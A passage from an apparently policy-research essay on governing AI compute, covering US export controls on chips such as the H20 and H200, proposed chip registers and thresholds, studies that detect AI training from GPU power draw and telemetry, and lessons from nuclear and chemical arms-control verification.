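Writing text with a finished model depends more on memory speed, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's, at 4 terabytes a second against 3.35. If the weights fill 70 gigabytes and the chip must read them all for each token, an H20 could write up to 57 tokens a second for a single user and an H100 up to 48, even though the H100 does nearly seven times as much arithmetic. A busy service answers many users from each reading of the weights, so the H100's arithmetic matters more there, but the H20 is still a good inference chip.

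TPP measures only arithmetic, so it did not capture this. Because BIS had removed the link condition, Nvidia could also give the H20 the H100's full 900-gigabyte-per-second links, which would have counted against the chip under the 2022 rule.

In April 2025 Nvidia told investors that the US government now required a licence to export the H20 to China, and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion that quarter, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. In July the government said it would grant licences after all. In about sixteen months the H20 had gone from unrestricted to blocked to eligible for a licence, though its specifications had not changed.

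### The H200 and the rules in late 2026

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and its TPP is more than six times the H20's.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. Officials now review applications to sell chips to China case by case if the chips have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Before, they would normally refuse. The rule's two examples are the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000, so it seems fairly clear that officials chose the products first and set the limits to fit them. Nvidia's newer B300 has a TPP of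 at least 36,000 and does not qualify.

Adding memory bandwidth repairs the blind spot that the H20 exposed. The other conditions concern things that no specification could express. The exporter must certify that:

- American customers will not have to wait longer for their orders
- shipments of a chip to China will not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States
- the buyer will screen its own customers, including those who would use the chips remotely
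- an independent American laboratory will test samples from each shipment

The laboratory test is the closest these rules come to an inspector's instrument, since it checks the maker's claims against the chip. But the test takes place before the chip leaves the United States, so it gives no information about what happens to the chip afterwards.

The limit on shipments restricts quantity, which matters more than the score of any one chip, but the limit is high. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s in the United States, it could send 500,000 to China. An H200 does 16-bit arithmetic as fast as an H100, so 500,000 of them could carry out 13 runs of 10^26 operations at the same time, each taking 90 days.

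Where the chip ships from also matters. Permission to send an H200 to China from a warehouse in a third country is still likely to be refused, though the chip is the same.

The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) that Washington at the same time raised import tariffs on chips defined by the same performance thresholds. JD Supra's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* explains that the tariffs include exemptions for American data centres, start-ups and consumers. Officials therefore used specifications to decide which chips the tariff covers and the buyer's purpose to decide who pays it.

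Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that selling the H200 to China under controlled conditions would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, claimed China was "rejecting" the chip.

The regulations still use TPP. A copy on CustomsMobile, current to 26 August 2026, requires anyone applying to export AI chips to state the total TPP of all the chips in the order. TPP began as a way to classify chips and now also measures their quantity, which is how a treaty might well use it.

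### Consoles and desktop supercomputers

Governments tried to control computers by speed long before they restricted AI chips. In 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4 was fast enough that American rules restricted its sale in some fifty countries. The US government soon raised the limit because ordinary desktop computers were about to pass it.

In April 2000 Japan's trade ministry placed the PlayStation 2 under export controls, reportedly because its graphics processor was good enough to help guide a missile. The idea had some merit, even if the decision looks silly now. In 2010 the US Air Force built a supercomputer that included more than 1,700 PlayStation 3s. But anyone could buy the consoles in a shop, and a rule on exporting single machines would not have prevented such a project.

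The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) says the American government's old formula for computer speed no longer distinguished between cheap machines built from ordinary microprocessors and the special-order computers that mattered for national security. One reason was that it gave credit for operations on short numbers, which multimedia programs had made common. Its replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance, is based on 64-bit arithmetic.

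Ignoring operations on short numbers was sensible in 2006, when the worry was about simulating weapons. But AI relies on shorter numbers, so a card like the RTX 5090 can have an unremarkable score on the 2006 measure and still be very good at AI. BIS therefore had to start counting the short operations again in 2022. It is quite possible that TPP will become outdated in the same way, since the rules had to add memory bandwidth after three years.

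### Limits that the seller builds in

Nvidia has also tried to separate uses, for commercial reasons. In 2021 it sold gaming cards such as the RTX 3060 with a limiter that roughly halved their speed when they mined Ethereum, so that miners would buy other products and leave the cards to gamers. It also relied on a licence clause that forbids using its gaming-card software in data centres. Neither measure stopped determined buyers from using the cards as they wished.

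### Counting every chip above a line

The American rules became complicated largely because officials wanted to stop some uses and leave others alone. An international agreement could avoid much of this complexity by counting every chip above a threshold, whatever its use, even though most of the owners are innocent.

A report by Aarne and Petrie, commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, concerns flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. These are secure processors, sealed against tampering, that would sit beside an AI chip and confirm what the chip had done or block certain jobs. Before states could require flexHEGs, they would have to agree on which chips count as relevant to AI. Aarne and Petrie think the American definition is imperfect but good enough to show that a workable definition is possible.

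They would set the threshold for registering data-centre chips quite low. Keeping a register is cheap, they argue, and if a modest chip later proves more dangerous than expected, inspectors will already know where it is. The register could begin with a census from chipmakers' sales records. Most of these chips belong to a fairly small number of multinational companies, and export controls already require those companies to keep records.

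They would probably exempt consumer GPUs, even those faster than the threshold. They say nobody is likely to train a leading model on home computers scattered across the internet, and that inspectors and intelligence agencies would soon notice a state or large company that gathered gaming cards in one place. If necessary, distributors could show documents proving that a random sample of cards went to ordinary customers.

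The claim supporting the exemption, that major companies do not use consumer GPUs at scale, has not held up well, given the reported purchases in China. But those companies were responding to an export ban and had no treaty to break. The exemption still makes sense if it covers a card in somebody's home but not thousands of cards in one hall. An inspector can count the cards in a hall without having to decide whether the maker "marketed" them for data centres.

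A common objection to thresholds is that better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips each year. Aarne and Petrie reply that the same algorithms help whoever has the most chips, so the leaders stay ahead and can use their better models to defend against weaker ones. An agreement would then only need to keep up with the frontier.

This works for rivalry between states, but it is less reassuring about a model that can help someone make a virus, because that model stays dangerous when a better one appears. The two writers accept that even small amounts of computing might threaten international security, in which case the world would have to rely on police and intelligence work. They also expect states to renegotiate the thresholds continually, and admit that nothing technical would stop a country that makes its own chips from ignoring them.

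### Lighter rules for chips with built-in limits

Burga accepts that blanket controls are too broad and proposes rewarding chipmakers for making chips that are easier to supervise.

Burga's case concerns the controls that BIS announced in January 2025, which extended restrictions on AI chips to most of the world and also covered the weights of some advanced models. The rule allowed each firm in a partly restricted country to import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, equal to 1,700 H100s, without a licence. It did not limit how many firms could do this, and Burga points out that a smuggler can set up a shell company online for a few thousand dollars. Twenty-two such companies could import enough H100s in a year for a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, but the same design problem would arise under almost any threshold.

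Burga would cut the allowance in the riskier countries to 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. A firm could keep the original allowance if its chips carried a new "High Security" certificate. To qualify, a chip would need tamper-resistant protections that help officials detect smuggling or make the chip hard to misuse.

The most practical example is checking a chip's location by timing its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply, and because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. The method can locate a chip only to within tens or hundreds of miles. Burga says that current advanced chips could support it. An owner could disconnect the chip, but its failure to reply would attract attention. Other features, such as an operating licence that expires unless officials renew it, would need years of research to make secure.

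This would give chips something like plutonium's gamma rays, a signal that reveals where the object is, but the signal would come from a designed mechanism that someone could attack. Burga accepts that, and would not use such features to justify sales to China or Russia because a determined state might defeat them. The proposal is therefore limited to friendly or neutral countries, so it would help against smugglers but be much less useful in an agreement between rivals.

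### Where to put the line

The choice of threshold depends on how many innocent owners it would affect and how difficult it would make cheating. The table compares four limits with the 37,000 H100s needed for a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days. The lowest comes from a draft treaty published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt work on superintelligence. The treaty would require monitoring of any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s.

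| Limit for each site or buyer, in H100s | Where it comes from | Time to finish the run within the limit | Sites or buyers needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Draft treaty | 570 years | 2,300 |
| 200 | Burga's proposed allowance | 46 years | 186 |
| 1,700 | The allowance in the January 2025 rule | 5.4 years | 22 |
| 3,000 | Roughly the US definition of a supercomputer | 3 years | 13 |

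A cheat could plausibly hide 13 sites, or find 22 people willing to sign for a delivery, but could not realistically hide 2,300 sites. Engineers would also struggle to train one model across that many. A low limit therefore gives far more certainty than a high one.

A limit of 16 H100s also affects far more people. By TPP, about 48 RTX 4090s equal 16 H100s, and a large gaming café or an animation studio might own that many. The university cluster of 64 H100s mentioned earlier is four times the limit, so its owners would have to register, and perhaps admit inspectors, because of a danger that their machine doesn't pose. Under a limit of 3,000, the owners affected would mostly be large companies and national laboratories with staff to handle the paperwork.

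The burden on lawful users depends on what the rule requires once their chips exceed the threshold. Declaring the chips takes little effort, whereas export controls stop the sale. Because the American rules apply by destination, a Chinese hospital or weather service that wanted an A100 after 2022 faced the same likely refusal as a weapons laboratory. BIS did not deny this, but replied to critics that China's mixing of military and civilian work had made it very hard to identify purely civilian sales. That is the usual reason for an overbroad rule, and a fair one if it is true.

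Companies that commented on the 2022 rules complained that the rules were so complex that only a few specialists could follow them, and that cautious firms would give up lawful sales. BIS disagreed, but in the same document it told one commenter that it was keeping the link-speed condition for AI chips, although the new text has no such condition. In 2026 it estimated that its H200 rule would add 100 licence applications a year and 28.3 hours of paperwork in total. That is about 17 minutes per application, which seems optimistic given everything an exporter must certify.

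A treaty could keep most of the certainty at lower cost by setting a low threshold but requiring little of owners just above it and more of those with tens of thousands of chips. A small owner might only have to report how many chips it has, where they are, and when it sells them. Inspectors would visit the large sites. The register would then help catch a cheat who collects chips from many small owners, because the sales would be either missing from it or unusually concentrated.

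A specification threshold can identify chips that are fast enough to matter, but it can't separate lawful owners from cheats who have the same chips. Makers will also build products just below whatever threshold states choose. Aarne and Petrie doubt that even their own device could simply detect malicious use. It could record far more than a specification shows, but it would have no reliable information about what people do with the results.

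## Can an inspector tell what a chip is computing?

A chip's power draw, unlike its specifications, changes with the program it runs. Each multiplication uses a little energy, each memory access uses more, and programs combine the two in different proportions. In 2026 several researchers tested whether an outsider could infer from power draw what kind of work a chip was doing. If so, an inspector could tell when two owners of identical chips were using them for different kinds of work.

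### Why training leaves a trace

Training repeats one cycle, called a step, many thousands of times. On a single chip each step has three phases:

- In the forward pass, the chip runs a batch of examples through the model, as in inference.
- In the backward pass, it starts from the error in those outputs and goes back through the layers, calculating how much each weight contributed, at about twice the cost of the forward pass.
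- In the parameter update, it shifts every weight slightly. (Parameters is another name for weights.) The arithmetic is light, but the chip has to fetch each weight from memory and write it back.

Training a model requires a backward pass and a weight update that inference does not. Training therefore takes about three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text, and an owner cannot train the model without this extra work. Power draw also dips during the update, because the arithmetic circuits mostly wait for memory.

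In a cluster, the chips also have to pool their corrections before they update the weights, and they do little arithmetic while they exchange data. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) describes a high-power computing phase alternating with a low-power communication phase about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a drop of about 30%, while *EasyRider* (2026) says that large clusters may shed 80–95% of their load in fractions of a second. The 37,000 H100s that could do 10^26 operations in 90 days draw about 26 megawatts, so their power draw would swing by 8 to 25 megawatts every second or so. Grid operators already treat these swings as an engineering problem.

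A chatbot service's power draw doesn't follow a regular cycle like training's, because users send questions at irregular times and the software adds and drops requests at every step. Some inference is more regular, though. Kimpson and his co-authors mention servers that only read prompts, and jobs that work through a long list of questions in bulk. Either might show a cycle similar to training's.

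### Reading the chip's own instruments

Nvidia's GPUs measure their own power draw, temperature, clock speeds and memory use, and any administrator can read these measurements without slowing the work down. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took nine such readings once a second while the chips ran 93 training workloads, 40 inference workloads and 19 non-AI workloads, such as physics simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. The tests covered nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, and totaled about 117 chip-hours.

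They then fitted a random forest, a program that combines several hundred decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a stretch of readings, such as whether the power draw repeats at regular intervals, and the trees' votes determine the answer. Using 30 seconds of readings, the forest was correct 98.2% of the time about whether a chip was training. It detected 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work.

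On these figures, training is about 32 times as likely as other work to set off the detector (98.9 ÷ 3.06). Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 1% chance that a chip which should be doing inference is secretly training. One positive result raises that to about 25%. This is much more informative than finding the chip, which barely changed her estimate, but she would still expect three out of four such results to be false. Repeating the test would help only if the errors were independent, and they probably aren't, because an unusual but innocent program is likely to look unusual every time.

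When Rahman and Tajdari fitted the forest to eight GPU models and tested it on undisguised work on the ninth, it was right at least 99% of the time, so a new chip might not need a new detector. They also tried 286 set-ups that involved no training, and in 101 of them the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic fell within the range for training. The detector therefore needs measurements of how the work changes over time, not just a snapshot.

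The weakness of this approach is that the owner's computer delivers the readings. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, point out that anyone with full control of that computer can reset, forge or suppress them, and that even the H100 has no sealed log. Rahman and Tajdari accept this. Their results assume honest readings, which would require tamper-resistant hardware that chipmakers do not yet offer. The method is more practical today for a cloud company that wants to know what its customers are doing, since the customers don't control the machines. (Rahman works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose draft treaty relies on inspectors being able to tell training from inference.)

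### A sensor on the power cable

An inspector who doesn't trust the owner's readings could bring her own instrument. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200. The probe senses the magnetic field around the cables, so it works without cutting them, and it took about ten million readings a second.

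Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings. They recorded the chip running inference and three forms of training on each of 17 openly available language models, which had between 4 billion and 21 billion weights. They also recorded 25 other conditions, including sorting, matrix multiplication and an idle chip. A random forest classified the recordings as training, inference or non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Always guessing the most common category would have scored 55%. They tested the forest only on models that were not in its training data, which is the right test because an inspector will rarely have a copy of the model she is looking for.

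The dip during the parameter update was the clearest sign of training. The instrument also took readings far faster than necessary, since accuracy was still about 95% at 38,000 readings a second, a 256th of the original rate.

In the recordings of inference, the chip processed batches of text but never generated any. A chatbot does both, and generating text loads the chip quite differently, so an inspector can't assume that the 97% would hold in a real service.

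### Checking against a declaration

Tom Kimpson, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, tried a different question. Instead of asking whether a chip is training, Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, asked whether it is doing what its owner declared. The method has four stages:

1. The owner declares every kind of work the chip will do. In this test that was reading prompts, writing text and sitting idle.
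2. The inspector records the current while the chip does each of these. The recordings form a reference.
3. Software cuts the live signal into overlapping five-second windows and scores how unlike the reference each one is.
4. If three out of five successive windows score above a threshold, the software raises an alarm.

The inspector can build the reference without examples of forbidden work, which is an advantage because nobody can collect examples of everything a cheat might do.

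Kimpson recorded the current on one H200 for 23.4 hours while it ran a model with 168 million weights. The day he set aside for testing included 188 complete episodes of hidden training during declared inference, lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The software caught all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

That last figure is less reassuring than it sounds because the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, and the alarm came during the idle time. The chip ran declared inference for only about 28 minutes, all of it generating text. There were no alarms in that time, but 28 minutes is so short that, by Kimpson's own estimate, the true rate could be as high as 6.3 an hour. The test therefore gives much better evidence about idle chips than about busy ones.

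An incomplete reference can also cause false alarms. When Kimpson left idle time out of it, the software's alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip sat idle. In a rougher check, using references that each covered only a few minutes of one session, the software flagged 29% of ordinary text-writing on other days. Other faults in the reference are worse because they can make the software miss training. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings, spread them over several sessions, and regularly test the monitor with training they run themselves.

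Kimpson also compared his method with the more usual one. He fitted two classifiers to different selections of Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings. On those recordings, his version of the usual method reached about 91% accuracy instead of 97%, partly because he used slower sampling and fewer measurements. On his own chip, one classifier labelled all of the prompt-reading as training, while the other labelled only 2.4% of it that way. An inspector could not have known beforehand which result to expect, which is the best argument for recording what is normal at each site.

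When the researchers deliberately disguised training, detection fell in some tests, and improved detectors partly restored it.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

One alarm in 8.8 hours is tolerable for one chip. Suppose that each chip in a data centre independently raises false alarms at the same rate:

10,000 chips ÷ 8.8 hours per alarm ≈ 1,100 alarms an hour

That is about one alarm every three seconds. A cluster of 37,000 chips would produce about 4,200 an hour. Kimpson's short test can't rule out a rate as high as 6.3 alarms an hour for each busy chip. At that rate, 10,000 busy chips would produce 63,000 alarms an hour, and no inspectorate could investigate even a thousandth of them.

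The inspector can consider the alarms together, however, because a large training run would set off thousands at once and keep them going. If an innocent chip is in alarm 0.1% of the time, the upper end of Kimpson's estimate for idle chips, about 10 of the 10,000 chips would be in alarm at any moment. If the alarms were independent, that number would practically never reach 50, so she could ignore alarms unless at least 100 chips were in alarm at once. A cheat using fewer than 100 H100s at full 16-bit speed could do at most about 7.7 × 10^23 operations in 90 days, less than 1% of 10^26.

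This works for limits on large runs but is little use against small ones. It also depends heavily on the chips being independent, which is doubtful because chips in one building share software, cooling and customers. If the owner installs a new version of the chatbot overnight, the current may change on all 10,000 chips at once. The inspector would then see the pattern she was told to worry about, even though the cause was innocent. Owners would have to announce such changes and let her record a new reference each time.

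### Small tests and large runs

The experiments were tiny compared with the training runs that worry governments. The table sets them beside Meta's run for Llama 3.1 405B.

| | Most chips working together | Largest model trained (billions of weights) | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 8 | 70 | 117 |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, undisguised work | 1 | 21 | 1.3 |
| Kimpson | 1 | 0.168 | 23.4 |
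| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 405 | 30.84 million |

It isn't obvious whether a computation is easier to identify from the power draw of a single chip or of a cluster. A chip running alone doesn't pause to communicate with other chips. Kimpson and colleagues found that the power draw of one A100 at full load, about 370 watts, varied by only 0.4% in time with the steps of its computation. Chips in a large cluster pause together, so the rise and fall in power draw should be much easier to see.

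They tested that idea on a simulated data centre. Their software follows the rhythm of the steps even when it speeds up or slows down, as happens in real runs when a chip overheats or a network link clogs. From five minutes of power readings for the whole site, it found at least 96% of the training runs that their owner had not tried to hide, with false alarms on 1% of the inference samples. Two readings a second were enough, and one meter on the incoming cable would be far cheaper than a probe on every chip.

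But nobody has yet tried this method on a real data centre. Power companies and data-centre owners don't share measurements at that scale, so the team based its simulated training on published characterisations and devised its own simulation of inference, which it has not checked against measurements. The 96% result therefore shows that the method can work if real inference is about as irregular as the team assumed.

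A separate problem is that Kimpson's declared work came from a single model, while a commercial service may run dozens, with demand that rises in the morning and falls at night. His reference would have to cover all of them, and he didn't test how well it works as the number of models grows.

### The sensor has to be there first

An inspector with a detector can identify plutonium by its radiation, but she can learn something from a chip's current only if her probe is already on the cable. To put it there, she has to know where the chip is and be let in by the owner. Gargiulo and Kulp say that their method needs physical access and probably a continuous presence on site. None of these instruments therefore helps to find a hidden data centre, and inspectors would still depend on satellites, sales records and informants for that.

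Even at a known site, the volume of data would be a practical obstacle. Kimpson's probe took about 200,000 readings a second, or about 35 gigabytes a day for one chip at two bytes per reading. For 37,000 chips the total would exceed a thousand terabytes a day, so the analysis would have to happen in the building, on equipment both sides had agreed not to tamper with.

Owners can also reasonably object that a rival state's fast probe might collect the secrets the data centre is meant to protect. Gargiulo and Kulp list earlier work in which researchers used physical traces of this kind to recover the design and weights of neural networks, and even to reconstruct users' text. A slow meter for the whole site presumably reveals much less about any one program. Rahman and Tajdari's once-a-second readings don't access the weights, data or code either, though the owner could forge them. An agreement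 would have to settle how fast the inspector's instrument may sample, and the rates above suggest that the limit could be fairly low.

### After the computation stops

A chip that has stopped training draws power like any other chip. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that power can fall massively after a long training run if no other job is waiting. That drop is a clue, but a company with a queue of jobs would avoid it by starting the next one. The hardware then keeps no record of what it did last week, whereas inspectors can still tell from the americium in plutonium, years later, when it was purified.

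This makes occasional visits a poor way to catch training. If inspectors make one unannounced visit a year, on a random day, the chance that they arrive during a 90-day run is 90 ÷ 365, or about 25%. For a 12-day run, the length of DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, it is about 3%. Even with perfect instruments, inspectors would miss most forbidden runs of these lengths, and could then find the resulting model only by finding its file.

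Sensors left in place solve part of this problem because their recordings remain after a computation ends. If a power meter has run all year, an inspector can use its records to investigate what 5,000 chips were doing in March. The records begin only when the meter is installed, so they can't show whether the owner had already trained a forbidden model. They also can't reveal weights copied from elsewhere, because a file stored on a disk draws no current.

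### A protein model and a forbidden model

Even if all these problems were solved and an inspector had a perfect detector of training in every data centre, she couldn't tell dangerous training from harmless training.

Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier recognises training even in models it wasn't trained on, because training has the same phases whatever the model is for. For the same reason, it can't distinguish one purpose from another. A model that predicts the properties of proteins can be a neural network much like a language model, with amino acids in place of words. Training it repeats a forward pass, a backward pass and an update, so if two clusters of the same size train a protein model and a forbidden model of similar design, their power draw may well look alike. This is an inference from how training works, since none of the three studies made the comparison.

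A better sensor would not necessarily help. A very good one might reveal a model's size and design, but not its training data, because the chip processes all text as lists of numbers, whether it is about viruses or gardening. Training data can make one model far more dangerous than another of the same design.

An alarm does not prove that anyone trained a model. In one of Kimpson's runs, the chip did all the work of training but discarded every update, so the model never changed. His software flagged every window of that run. It was also in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip did undeclared work unrelated to AI. An owner who switched a chip from a chatbot to a fluid simulation without telling the inspector would look as guilty as one who switched to training.

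A detector of training would also miss two kinds of work that count as inference: running a forbidden model trained elsewhere, and generating practice answers for a model that is being trained by reinforcement learning. Kimpson's check might detect a switch to a different model if the chip drew a different enough current, but he used only one model, so nobody knows.

Most proposed agreements would permit some training and forbid runs above a certain size, so an inspector would need to know how much computation took place. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their detector for whole data centres would pick up permitted training as readily as forbidden training. Every operation uses energy, so an inspector could try to estimate the amount of computation from power draw. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows that power draw alone puts only a loose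 upper bound on hidden computation, though the bound becomes much tighter if the inspector can re-run the declared work and certain other conditions hold.

### What a declared-work check can support

A declared-work check avoids some of these difficulties because it doesn't depend on recognising danger. If owners promise to run only what they have declared, then undeclared work is a breach whether or not it is training, much as undeclared plutonium is a breach whether or not anyone is building a bomb. Kimpson compares an alarm to what the IAEA calls an anomaly. It gives the inspector a reason to ask questions but doesn't establish a violation, and the owner may have a good explanation. Because the alarm comes with a time and a list of chips, she can request the job records for those chips, compare them with what the owner declared, and ask to have the job run again while she watches.

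The check may be most useful when it raises no alarm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that sensors watch a hall for a year, and that an alarm involving at least 1,000 chips would occur at 95% of halls with a hidden run and at 10% of innocent ones, because somebody forgot to announce a software change. An alarm raises the probability of a hidden run from 1% to only about 9%, so the inspector should ask questions before accusing anyone. A year without an alarm lowers it from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,800. That is stronger assurance than she could get by counting the chips, and it doesn't reveal what the chatbot said to anyone. It holds only while the sensors work, which is why Kimpson's advice to test them with known training matters.

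The inspector can also use the sensors to set an upper limit on hidden work without the energy bill. If they show that no more than 1,000 H100s departed from the declared work at any time in 90 days, the hidden work can't have exceeded about 7.7 × 10^24 operations, even at the chips' full 16-bit speed. That is a thirteenth of 10^26, so she can rule out a forbidden run of 10^26 operations in that hall without knowing what the 1,000 chips were doing. She would still have to add up the hidden work possible in the other halls.

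All this works well for a building that does a few things steadily, such as serving one company's chatbot, but poorly for a cloud company, whose customers change their programs whenever they like and which may not know what they are running. It is also little help where the declared work includes training. In the earlier example of a company with 500,000 H100s, the check could cover most of the inference chips. But the 167,000 chips not used for inference would be training experimental models with the inspector's permission, and a forbidden run needs fewer than a quarter of those. To check them, the inspector would have to see the owner's records of how large each job was and what data went into it.

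## How do arms-control regimes treat things that are dangerous only in some uses?

Governments were trying to control goods with both peaceful and harmful uses long before AI chips existed. A chemical used in ballpoint ink is also used to make mustard gas, and a strong aluminium tube can become a rocket casing or part of a uranium centrifuge. Some of the methods negotiators developed for such goods suit chips better than plutonium accounting does, because they don't require the object to be dangerous in itself.

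### The chip as a centrifuge

Sastry and colleagues compare AI development with uranium enrichment, likening a chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. Miners dig up uranium ore, mills turn it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and enrichment plants turn that into uranium of low or high grade. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train models of low or high ability. Sastry and colleagues point out that the match is loose in one place, because a plant processes uranium, whereas a chip is a machine that processes data.

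Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that splits most readily. Enrichment plants can raise that share with centrifuges, which are cylinders that spin uranium gas very fast. The spin pushes the slightly heavier uranium-238 towards the wall, so the gas near the axis becomes a little richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge has only a small effect, so a plant passes the gas through a long series of them. Operators making fuel for a power station usually stop at 3–5% uranium-235, but the same machines can produce bomb material if operators continue to about 90%.

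Engineers measure the effort in separative work units:

work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

P, W and F are the masses of product, waste and feed in kilograms, and p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in each. If the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235, the formula gives:

- about 6.2 units to make 1 kg of reactor fuel (4.5%) from natural uranium
- about 193 units to make 1 kg of bomb-grade uranium (90%) from natural uranium
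- about 60 units to make 1 kg of bomb-grade uranium from reactor fuel

About 69% of the work of enriching uranium to bomb grade is done by the time it is ordinary reactor fuel. A large power reactor uses roughly 20 tonnes of fuel a year, which takes about 125,000 units of enrichment work to produce. The IAEA's significant quantity, 25 kg of uranium-235, takes about 5,400. A plant that fuels a single reactor could therefore do the enrichment work for a bomb in about 16 days from natural uranium, or five from its own stock of fuel, though operators would need extra time to rearrange the pipes. Sastry and colleagues call the minimum time to produce a bomb's worth of material the "breakout time", and say that enrichment capacity is a key focus of non-proliferation work because it largely determines that time.

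Like an enrichment plant, a large cluster of AI chips has a breakout time. A cluster of 37,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days, so its breakout time is 90 days, whatever it is doing now. Separative work is also a good counterpart to a count of operations, since both measure how much work the machines have done.

The comparison with AI chips fails when it comes to the product. Uranium keeps its enrichment level, and an inspector can measure it years later from its gamma rays or from a few specks of dust. In January 2023, IAEA inspectors took samples at Fordow, an Iranian enrichment plant, and found particles enriched to as much as 83.7%, although Iran had declared a maximum of 60%. Iran blamed unintended fluctuations. The inspectors could identify the discrepancy without knowing Iran's intentions.

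Model weights have no marker of this kind. The size of the file shows roughly how many weights there are, but not what the model can do. An inspector would have to run the model and test it, and tests can miss abilities that a skilled user would find. If the owner has encrypted the file, the inspector can't tell that it is a model. The number of training operations is the closest thing to an enrichment level, which is one reason lawmakers use it, but the weights don't contain a record of it, so somebody has to count the operations during the training run.

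Enrichment level is also a better indicator of use, since, as Sastry and colleagues concede, enriched uranium has a narrower range of likely uses than a capable model. Hardly anyone wants a uranium centrifuge except to enrich uranium, so undeclared centrifuges are strong evidence of a secret enrichment programme. Undeclared GPUs, however, might belong to an animation studio that forgot to declare them.

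### What carries over from nuclear inspection

Nuclear arms control can offer useful methods for AI even if the analogy between chips and plutonium is weaker. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how states checked three kinds of nuclear agreement: treaties against the spread of weapons, treaties limiting American and Soviet (later Russian) arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest inspection system in each group had no known major failure. Earlier, weaker systems failed, most seriously in Iraq, which ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to facilities that the IAEA was inspecting. Inspectors learned how far the programme had got only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

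The early IAEA system could miss secret nuclear sites because its designers concentrated on declared ones. Negotiators assumed, among other things, that intelligence agencies would find the rest. After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, states gave the agency wider powers to look for undeclared work. Chip inspections would face the same problem, since even perfect checks of every declared data centre would reveal nothing about an undeclared one. The problem is worse for chips because so many people own them for innocent reasons.

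Baker concludes that inspecting large-scale AI training could be about as hard as nuclear problems that states have already solved, on two conditions. Engineers would have to develop affordable ways for a chip to show what it has done without exposing its owner's secrets, such as a log that reveals tampering. States should also set up a limited inspection system early and extend its powers later, since every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one.

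Baker's evidence on secrecy is encouraging. Companies and governments would object to foreign inspectors near their AI hardware, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Under New START, the host put a soft cover over the front end of an opened missile so that inspectors could count the warheads without seeing their design. Baker also roughly estimates that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less.

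These conclusions depend on chips with built-in verification, which don't yet exist in a form that rivals would trust. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) similarly think that inspectors visiting a data centre could judge its size, but would probably need chips with activity logs to detect unauthorised training. For undeclared sites, they suggest using satellites, customs records, energy data and whistleblowers. They also list ways to evade these methods, such as building underground, pumping heat into a large body of water, or using older chips.

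Baker's cost estimate also depends on commodity chips offering no loophole. That condition looked safer in 2023, before reports that Chinese companies were buying gaming cards in bulk for AI. An agreement would now have to count large halls of those cards too. Baker accepts that a record with no known major failures partly reflects what came to light, and he found only a few known attempts at serious cheating under the strongest systems.

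### The Chemical Weapons Convention: defining a weapon by its purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers substances that millions of people use lawfully. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces it. Article II defines a chemical weapon by purpose. Toxic chemicals and their precursors (ingredients) are weapons unless they are intended for permitted purposes, such as industry, farming, medicine or research, and only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

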